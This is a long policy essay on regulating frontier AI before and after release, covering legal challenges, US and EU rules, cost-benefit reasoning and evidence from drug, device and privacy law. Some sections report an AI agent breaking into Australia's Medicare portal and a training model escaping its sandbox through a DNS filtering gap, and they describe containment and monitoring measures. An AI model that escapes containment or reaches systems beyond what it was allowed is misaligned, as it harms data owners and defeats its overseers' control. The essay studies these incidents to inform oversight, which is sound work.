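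Defenders of a mandatory check reply that it regulates what a model can do, not what anyone wants to express. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges agreed that code is speech but found that the law targeted the program's function. A law of that kind must serve an important public purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary, and preventing mass deaths would clearly be an important purpose.

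The reply works best for an AI agent that breaks into computers, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone reading its words. It is weaker for a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, because the danger is in the explanation itself. The government has sometimes won even when the danger was in the content. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing a description of how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after others published similar material. The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend because it excludes information already available in much the same form elsewhere.

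A check's procedure could matter as much as its purpose. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to carry the burden of proof, decide within a short fixed period, and leave the final decision to a court that would rule promptly. If judges applied those conditions to AI models, *Certified Safe* would be the most vulnerable to challenge, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer and treats the lack of a decision as a refusal. Those same features make approval protective. OpenAI's blueprint would be the least vulnerable, since CAISI can't forbid anything.

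The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would meet two of the conditions, because the Secretary carries the burden and has deadlines. But the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until he issues a final one, except for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. A developer that objected only that a particular order silenced its model might not fit the exception, and would then have to wait up to 45 days.

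The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. If higher courts agree, much of the free-speech objection would no longer apply to hosted chatbots, though developers who publish weights and code could still rely on the software cases.

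### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and has also been referred to the science committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act doesn't appear to have moved since.

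On 19 November two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, outlined a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act. It would also require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would give the government emergency authority to stop dangerous models. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Its sponsors are still collecting comments on the text.

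Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Trahan could then lead a new version of the FRONTIER Act as a member of the majority, but the bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. In his June 2026 order, Trump expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing.

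## Risks that arise before or after release

Most AI laws and bills apply their main check when a developer releases a model. By then, the developer may have used the model internally for months. After release, the developer will keep retraining it and customers will connect it to new tools. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

### Internal use and the law

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a company places a system or model on the market when it first supplies the system or model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or starts using the system itself in the EU for its intended purpose. An employer that builds a CV-screening tool for its own recruiters therefore has to meet the high-risk requirements, even if it never sells the tool.

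Only AI systems can be "put into service" under the Act, so the duties for general-purpose models depend on whether the company places the model on the market. Recital 97 exempts a provider's own model from these duties if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Suppose an unreleased model writes much of the code for the chatbot Heron. Lawyers could disagree about whether that work is essential to providing Heron, but a developer that uses the model this way in California may be outside the Act's scope anyway.

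The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development, but not testing in real-world conditions. It defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to show whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Training an agent on live websites doesn't fit this definition well, even though the agent is acting in the real world.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to assess systemic risks during development, with lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training compute. The full risk assessment isn't due until release. Signatories must also protect unreleased model weights from theft.

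In California, a large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use. The developer must also summarize its assessments of those risks for the state's emergency services office every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The office can't order the developer to stop using a model. The FRONTIER Act would have licensed assessors examine models that the largest developers use only internally.

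### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A model can be more dangerous inside the company that develops it than after release, because its safety training may be unfinished and researchers may use it on a larger scale than any customer could. For example, OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids.

Safety testing is itself risky. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face in the summer were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. A law that requires such tests before release makes someone run a dangerous model, so it should set rules for containing the model during the test.

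On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI was training on search tasks in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

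OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. No regulator ordered the pause. The company decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new training run instead. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the model's limited access to a configuration error.

In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. Until then, it hadn't monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covered. That is a lot of computing power, and a developer in a close race would be tempted to cut the monitoring if no rule required it.

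### Reviews before each stage

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

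Internal deployment carries different risks because employees use the model for real work, so it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it, and replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model would behave. External deployment requires more tests, and outsiders run some of them for the most capable models.

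A developer's internal use of a model can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. In limited internal use, it failed in ways that existing pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. A regulator could ask for similar evidence from internal use before a public release.

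If developers need permission to train, a regulator must decide before there is a model to test. Reviews during development also avoid this problem, because by the middle of a training run the developer can examine a partly trained model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

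These reviews can stop a release. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). But the company still sets the bar and decides whether a model meets it. Four outside organisations, including METR, began assessments inside OpenAI in November, as the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, agrees that risks now emerge during development, but says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

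### Updates, fine-tuning and new tools

In the EU, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes such a change and the system remains high-risk, that company takes over the provider's duties.

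Suppose the CV-screening company states in its technical file that it will retrain the tool every three months and keep the ratio between women's and men's shortlisting rates above 90%. A retrained version with a ratio of 93% doesn't need a new assessment if the file covers the change. If the company starts selling the tool for choosing which employees to dismiss, it has changed the intended purpose and must assess the tool again.

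The FDA has a similar procedure for medical AI. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow software that marks possible tumours to learn from new scans as long as it still finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test images. Using the software on a different organ would normally require another review.

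The law also tries to keep devices from differing more and more from the ones the FDA examined. A company seeking clearance on the basis that its product resembles an existing device must compare it with the version the agency cleared or approved, without any changes later made under the plan.

A similar plan for Heron might allow monthly retraining while the model scores below 60% on expert virology questions, and require a new review before it can send emails. This would spare the regulator many routine reviews. Such a plan works less well for a general model than for a scanner, because retraining might give Heron a dangerous ability that none of the agreed tests measure.

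Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much compute that was, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for originals with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for others. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

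Heron's model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a modifier would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁴. Suppose a chain of clinics fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of medical text. With 100 billion parameters, that takes:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The clinics used about 1/3,300 of the compute that would make them a model provider. The guideline sensibly spares thousands of small businesses from documenting a model they only adapted. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take far less compute than the clinics used, and connecting a model to a laboratory robot takes no training.

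Heron's developer remains responsible for the model if it makes the change itself. Under the Code of Practice, if a planned change would undermine a signatory's earlier safety argument, the signatory must finish a new risk assessment before offering the changed model. The signatory decides whether a change is that serious.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can switch off a hosted chatbot, but not the copies of a model that people have downloaded. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and eight days later a researcher finds that an hour of fine-tuning makes the model help users make nerve agents. An authority could order the company and the download sites to remove the files, but anyone who already has a copy could keep using it. Someone who wants to make a nerve agent has no reason to install a corrected version.

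A rule that relies on withdrawing unsafe models offers little protection once weights are public. The developer needs good enough evidence of safety before publication, and can't rely on filters or account checks, which users can remove. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, even after testers have fine-tuned it as an attacker would. This sets a higher standard for open models than for hosted ones with the same abilities.

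Open models also have safety advantages. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) argue that publishing weights lets independent researchers examine a model and people outside the company develop safeguards. They add that developers who control the whole system can avoid unexpected updates. If the start-up with the travel assistant had downloaded a fixed copy of Heron's model, its safety case wouldn't have gone out of date when Heron's maker changed the model. These advantages are good reasons to publish most models, but they don't help if a published model turns out to be useful for mass killing.

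A national check is even harder to apply to foreign models already in wide use. Many companies outside China build products on Chinese models with downloadable weights. If a government later found such a model dangerous, each company would have to replace it in its products, and the copies on its servers would keep working until it did.

A legislature can restrict the companies that use open-weight models from abroad, but it has little power over the foreign developers that publish them online. A ban based on a model's country of origin is simple to apply, but it doesn't distinguish between safe and dangerous models. A government could also test the models itself, since it can download the weights without the developer's cooperation. It could then warn companies about particular models or prohibit their use for sensitive purposes, but it couldn't remove copies from criminals' computers.

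The EU's rules cover foreign developers that place models on its market. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines. A small European firm could then have to document how a Chinese laboratory trained a model.

### Monitoring and staged release

After selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as customers use it. The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone died and two days if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. Deployers must also watch for problems, suspend use if they see a serious risk, and tell the provider. For the CV-screening tool, employers' results could reveal discrimination that 4,000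 test applications did not.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Suppose Heron gives lethal advice in one conversation in a million. If 10,000 people each have ten conversations a day with it for two weeks, they will have 1.4 million conversations, with about a 75% chance that at least one includes lethal advice. At ten million conversations a day, about 140 would include it over the same two weeks. The smaller release exposes far fewer people, but it helps only if someone notices the bad advice before the wider launch.

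Staged release is less informative about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be among the first approved users. Developers can keep restricting access to the most dangerous abilities after launch. OpenAI offers some of its cybersecurity and biology tools only to experts it has vetted. It also investigates patterns across accounts, which can expose someone who has split a dangerous request among several. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* treats tests before deployment as a way to set release conditions and design safeguards, which developers then continue to refine.

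### Whether a test would have prevented the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

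A test before public release could not have prevented this, because the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Good tests of an earlier version might have shown that it would get around barriers to finish a task, but more tests would not have helped much if nobody looked at the results. The run on 19 June was itself strong evidence of that behaviour, and OpenAI's security team recorded it only by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.

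Containment would have been more effective, because an agent without internet access can't reach a government portal. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without it. This makes training less realistic, so an agent that has practised only on stored copies of websites may behave differently on live ones. Medicare's security mattered too, since a human hacker could have used the same flaw.

OpenAI recorded the breach about 54 days after it happened and emailed the Australian agency that runs Medicare 29 days after that. A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's, counted from discovery, could have shortened this 83-day delay by at most 26 days, and only if the law covered a breach in which nobody was hurt. Faster monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, as the 15-minute alert in September suggests.

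OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff didn't see it until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). A reporting law should therefore name an office that can act at once. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A law that applied only to released models would not cover the agent that broke into Medicare.

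## The costs and benefits of strict rules before release

A regulator that checks AI models before release can make two mistakes. It can let through a model that does serious harm, or it can hold back one that would have done a lot of good. A stricter regulator makes the first mistake less often and the second more often, unless its tests also improve.

People notice the harm from releasing a dangerous product more than the harm from delaying a useful one. Victims of a dangerous product often know who harmed them, but people who would have benefited from a delayed product rarely know what they missed. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against pre-approval, argues that this makes officials too cautious. Its example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve for high blood pressure until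 1978. According to the essay, experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. AI developers are biased toward releasing too early, because they earn most of their money from a model after they release it.

### A rough test

A check before release is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds its costs:

p·s·L > d·b + (1 − p)·f·V + C

The left side is the expected harm the check prevents. The right side is the sum of the benefits lost through delay, the value of safe models the regulator wrongly blocks, and the cost of compliance. The table gives made-up values for one frontier model, such as Heron's third model.

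| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model would do serious harm without the check | 1% or 2% |
| s | Share of harmful models that the check catches | 60% |
| L | Loss if a harmful model gets out | $50 billion |
| d | Length of the delay | 1 month |
| b | Benefit lost per month of delay | $200 million |
| f | Share of safe models wrongly blocked | 5% |
| V | Value lost when a safe model is blocked | $2 billion |
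| C | Cost of compliance | $10 million |

If the chance of harm is 1%, the check prevents 0.01 × 0.6 × $50 billion = $300 million of expected harm. It costs $200 million in delay, $99 million in wrongly blocked models and $10 million in compliance, or $309 million in all, so it roughly breaks even. If the chance is 2%, the check prevents $600 million of expected harm, nearly twice its cost of $308 million.

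Like the FRONTIER Act's standard, the formula depends on a probability that nobody can measure, so it can't settle the argument, but it can help show which values matter. With the values in the table, the check breaks even when that probability is about 1.03%. The break-even point rises to about 2.4% if the review takes three months, and to about 3.1% if it takes one month but catches only 20% of harmful models. Doubling the compliance cost barely changes it, so for a frontier model, the speed and accuracy of the review matter much more than the paperwork.

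The monthly benefit, b, is easy to overestimate. It should include only what the new model offers beyond the models people already use, which may be little if five competitors have something similar. The chance of harm, p, should likewise count only dangers the developer would have missed or ignored without the check.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The loss from a bad release often depends on how quickly someone can stop the harm. Suppose a fault in Heron does $1 billion of damage a day. If nobody finds it for 50 days, the loss is $50 billion. If monitoring finds it in five days and the company switches Heron off, the loss is $5 billion, and a check before release is worth its cost only if the chance of such a fault is above 10%. Good monitoring can therefore provide much of the protection that a check would, as long as the company can stop the harm once it finds the fault.

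Monitoring a model after release helps much less if the company has published the model's weights, or if the harm is a pandemic, because a wrong release then can't be undone. A regulator that wrongly refuses a model can usually reverse the decision a month later. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It is a reason to delay release even when the expected harms and benefits are equal, but only if someone uses the delay to learn more about the model.

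Very large losses make the formula hard to use. If the loss is $5 trillion, the check breaks even at a chance of about one in 10,000. For even larger losses, the check would be worth its cost at probabilities far too small to measure, and the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction. Delay can also do permanent harm, as it did to patients who died before propranolol was approved. A regulator that counts only the irreversible harm from releasing a model will be too strict.

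### The drug law of 1962

The formula leaves out products that companies never develop because the check would make them too expensive. Economists have studied this loss for medicines since the 1970s. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, examined the US law that made drug companies prove their products work. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

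Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by fitting a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs from earlier prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than actually appeared. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

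Peltzman then compared the value of the effective drugs that patients had lost with the money they no longer wasted on ineffective ones. By his estimate, the law did as much net harm to patients as a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases. The law also seemed to keep out good and bad drugs alike. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he found reason to doubt the value of 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The proportion fell by about half, but he thought the statistical evidence was too weak to show a real change. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect.

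Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman blamed the law for everything his model couldn't explain. Companies may have run out of easy discoveries. Independently of the law, safety tests were becoming more sophisticated and expensive, and thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers warier of new drugs.

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly in the 1960s. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which suggests that much of the American decline had other causes. After allowing for Britain's decline, they estimated that the American law had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3. That is still a large effect, though their British data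 included only two years before the law changed.

These studies provide little evidence about whether the benefits of a safety check on AI would exceed its costs. Peltzman left the law's effect on drug safety to a separate work, so his calculation omits the main purpose of a check on frontier models. The law's main new requirement was proof of effectiveness, which few AI proposals include. The studies are better evidence that expensive tests discourage development, but this effect may be weaker for frontier models. If a model costs $1 billion to train, tests costing $10 million add only 1% to the cost.

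### Stents, contact lenses and ventilator tubing

Research on medical devices covers both the costs and the benefits of strict rules before release. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied coronary stents (small tubes that hold heart arteries open) from 2004 to 2013. The EU required evidence that a stent was safe, while the United States also required evidence that it worked, usually from a large trial. European doctors could choose from 39 stents, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe about ten months earlier.

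Europeans knew less about the stents they were getting. Researchers had published a clinical trial for 85% of the stents approved in the United States, but for only 20% of those sold only in Europe. When a stent was going through an American trial, European hospitals gradually used it more, and their use of it varied less over time. Neither happened with other stents. Grennan and Town infer that doctors valued the trial results and learned little from using stents that had none.

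One economic model suggests that American testing requirements for stents were about right. The EU could have increased the total benefit to patients and companies by 3 to 7% by requiring trials at least 16 months longer. Europe would have been 6.4% worse off without the tests that the United States paid for. A country that requires AI tests may help others in the same way if it publishes the results.

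Both regions required proof of safety, so the study can't show what would happen without that requirement. Stents are also easier to test than chatbots because they do one job and specialists choose them. In a summary for LSE's business blog, Grennan and Town warn against extrapolating carelessly from stents.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some medical devices. The agency sorts devices into three classes, and Class III has the strictest requirements. When it moved devices such as soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140 to 315% relative to similar devices. When it moved simpler devices, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, the number of new companies entering the market rose by 72%, and the price of outpatient procedures that used the devices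 fell by 32%.

Looser rules didn't clearly make the devices more dangerous. Serious adverse events rose slightly after the move to Class II, though the rise wasn't statistically significant, and they fell after the move to Class I. Rogers attributes the fall partly to liability. Manufacturers of Class II devices could argue in court that they had complied with the FDA's rules, and they lost that defence when those rules no longer applied. Safety improved mainly at larger companies, which can't escape a big judgment by going bankrupt.

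The safety results are less certain than the innovation results. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a discussion of an earlier version, Fiedler points out that the FDA's database of adverse events began to include more types of report during the 1990s, when many devices moved to Class I. This could distort comparisons from before and after deregulation. Fiedler also doubts that the results apply to other Class III devices, because the ones for which the FDA chose to relax the rules were unusual.

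Rogers found that loosening the rules worked best for mature products, which failed in ways manufacturers already understood. Heron's third model is more like a new heart implant than ventilator tubing, because its maker is still discovering what it can do. The results support checking unfamiliar models strictly at first and less strictly later, but regulators may be slow to relax the rules. The FDA, for example, took nearly ten years to reclassify contact lenses. An AI law could require the regulator to either justify each test again every two years or drop it.

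### What GDPR did to apps and investment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is the closest European precedent for broad rules on software. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

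The missing apps included some that many people would have used. The number of apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as sharply as the total, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%. They don't put a value on the extra privacy, which would have to be weighed against that loss.

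The law applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever it is based, so the researchers struggled to find apps that it didn't affect. Their estimates therefore rely heavily on comparing the periods before and after it took effect, and other changes in 2018 may have affected the results. Their survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

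Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in those in the United States and elsewhere. The number of deals and the amounts raised both fell in the EU relative to the other places, and the declines were largest for new companies and those that relied on data. The researchers found the decline within a year of the law taking effect, using the investment databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*.

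The research group DCI, which promoted an analysis by two of the researchers, reported 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal, but said the long-term effects were unclear. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) later found that American investors had pulled back from the EU in favour of companies closer to home. The investors partly made up for this by investing alongside European partners.

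These results are more relevant to the AI Act's high-risk rules than to a check on frontier models. GDPR affected a huge number of small developers, many of whom earned little from each app. The high-risk rules will also apply to small companies, but only if their products have uses listed in the Act. A law that covered ten frontier developers couldn't directly cause thousands of small apps to disappear, but it might do so indirectly if it delayed the models they run on.

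### What compliance with the AI Act might cost

In 2021, the Commission estimated that the provider of an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the proposal's requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying that it had met them. Together, these costs equal 5 to 9% of the system's value. Deployers would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

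A study commissioned for the proposal estimated higher costs for companies starting from nothing. They would spend about €29,000 on each system, or 17% of its value, and between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality management system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes strict AI rules, relied on this study for its 2021 estimate that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only if a company was not already doing any of the required work.

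The low and high estimates differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about what companies would do without the Act. If the CV-screening company from the earlier example already tests for bias and keeps records, the Act adds little to its costs. All these estimates predate the final text and the Digital Omnibus, and none includes the cost of waiting for standards.

For a small company, the cost of compliance matters more than the cost of delay. Suppose, using invented figures, that the CV-screening tool has a 10% chance of discriminating seriously, that this would cost applicants €5 million, and that the required tests would catch half of such faults. The check then prevents €250,000 of expected harm. If compliance costs €215,000, a month's delay €20,000, and wrongly blocked tools €18,000, the total is €253,000, so the check roughly breaks even, as it did for Heron. But compliance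 is 85% of the cost here, compared with about 3% for Heron. If the Omnibus's proportionate rules for small companies saved €100,000 without weakening the tests, the check's benefits would clearly exceed its costs.

### The Draghi report and Europe's lag

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness at the Commission's request. He reported that American developers had produced about 70% of foundation models since 2017. He partly blamed regulation, counting around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and warned that GDPR and the AI Act overlapped. A year later, he called for the EU to pause the high-risk rules until it better understood their drawbacks.

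The report gave other reasons for Europe's lag. The EU attracted 5% of the world's venture capital, while the United States attracted 52%. European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a great deal to data centre operators. They also faced separate national markets, and many successful start-ups moved abroad to raise money. To catch up across the economy, the EU would need to invest an extra €750–800 billion a year.

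The AI Act can't have caused most of this lag, because American developers were far ahead before the Commission proposed it in 2021, and none of its rules applied until 2025. The prospect of regulation may have discouraged some investors in the meantime, but repealing the Act wouldn't make electricity cheaper or create larger investment funds.

Companies have launched several AI products later in the EU than elsewhere. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. Meta postponed its assistant in 2024 after the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on users' posts, and launched a limited version in March 2025. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones about five months after American ones, a delay Apple blamed on EU competition law.

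These delays came from laws other than the AI Act, though they are sometimes cited as evidence against it. They show that legal uncertainty can postpone a product by months without anyone formally refusing it. They probably harmed users less than a delayed drug harms patients, since Europeans could use other chatbots while they waited.

### Whether pre-approval would backfire

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro makes the Center for Data Innovation's case against mandatory review in the United States. He accepts that frontier models pose real security risks but argues that government review would be too slow. *An FDA for AI* adds that delaying a model could slow progress across the economy, because people might have used it to diagnose diseases, discover drugs or find weaknesses in software.

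A 30-day review would avoid most of this delay. The essay's comparison with propranolol also assumes that the delayed model can do something important that no existing model can. That may be true of some models, and a regulator could review those first.

Castro also argues that foreign developers would keep publishing open models, so criminals could get similar abilities elsewhere. This reduces s in the formula, because a check that blocks an American model prevents less harm if a foreign one can do the same damage. But if the foreign model arrives six months later, banks and hospitals still have six months to repair their systems, and how much this helps depends on whether they use the time.

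Castro's third objection is that officials would use approval to reward or punish companies. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 makes this plausible. But the department acted without an approval law, so rejecting one doesn't prevent political interference. Even the Cato Institute considers the present arrangement worse than an open licensing law. Instead of requiring approval, Castro would give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with developers, and improve computer security generally. His plan relies on developers to act on bad test results.

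### The argument over the Omnibus

In Europe, the argument is mostly about rules that already exist. Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Digital Omnibus only bought time by postponing the high-risk rules. A provider that can't comply because a standard is missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. The standards are meant to cover fields as different as healthcare and policing, so one that suits hospitals may be of little use to the police. The Omnibus lets one notified body check a product under several laws, but few bodies have the necessary expertise.

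Raposo thinks the Omnibus worked well where it addressed a specific problem, as with the ban on AI-generated intimate images. She doubts that complicated rules protect people's rights, because only companies with plenty of lawyers can navigate them. Industry groups wanted more than a delay. Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called for a higher compute threshold for models with systemic risk.

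Defenders of the original timetable blame governments for the missing standards and authorities. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the Commission should have provided guidance, money, enforcement and timely standards instead of reopening the law. The head of TIC Council, which represents assessment companies, told Armangau that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Without those authorities, nobody could authorise notified bodies. If a company waits six months because its government hasn't appointed an authority, the delay results from poor administration, not from the safety requirement itself.

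Consumer groups emphasise the harm that continues in the meantime. Finance Watch warned that a biased model could deny people loans without their knowledge. People can't easily sue over a decision they don't know an AI system made, so a check before sale may be their best protection.

A developer's own tests can also miss serious faults. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A trial in a few hospitals that hadn't helped develop the tool might have revealed these problems before others bought it.

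Supporters also expect clear rules to help business. The Good Lobby (2026) says the AI Act promises trust and a level playing field, but worries that the rules have become too complicated to deliver them. The stent study gives some support to the trust argument, since doctors used products more when they had good evidence about them. A CE marking based on the provider's own assessment may not have the same effect.

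Legal certainty matters to both sides. A company can plan for a strict rule if it knows what the rule requires and when it starts. The Omnibus gave companies more time, but it put those that had prepared for the original date at a disadvantage, because they had paid for compliance that their competitors could put off. If companies expect another postponement, fewer will prepare for the next deadline.

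### Thresholds and sandboxes for small companies

Large companies can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more sales. A quality management system costing €193,000 to €330,000 would take 5 to 8% of the CV-screening company's annual sales of €4 million, but only about 0.003% of the sales of a company that sells €10 billion a year. The same rule can therefore protect the larger company from competition, even if nobody intended it to.

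Size thresholds reduce this problem but create others. A small company's hiring tool can discriminate as badly as a large company's, so exempting small companies from the high-risk rules would leave some applicants unprotected. A threshold is easier to justify for frontier models because few small companies can afford to train them. Raposo objects that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model exceeds the EU's compute threshold. This seems a minor problem, since a developer that trains a model that large should know roughly how much compute it used.

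A company may also avoid growing past a threshold if crossing it would sharply raise its costs. If a $5 million outside assessment is required once annual revenue reaches $500 million, a company with $499 million has a reason to delay a sale until the next year. Legislators could phase in the duties or have a public body pay for a small developer's first assessment.

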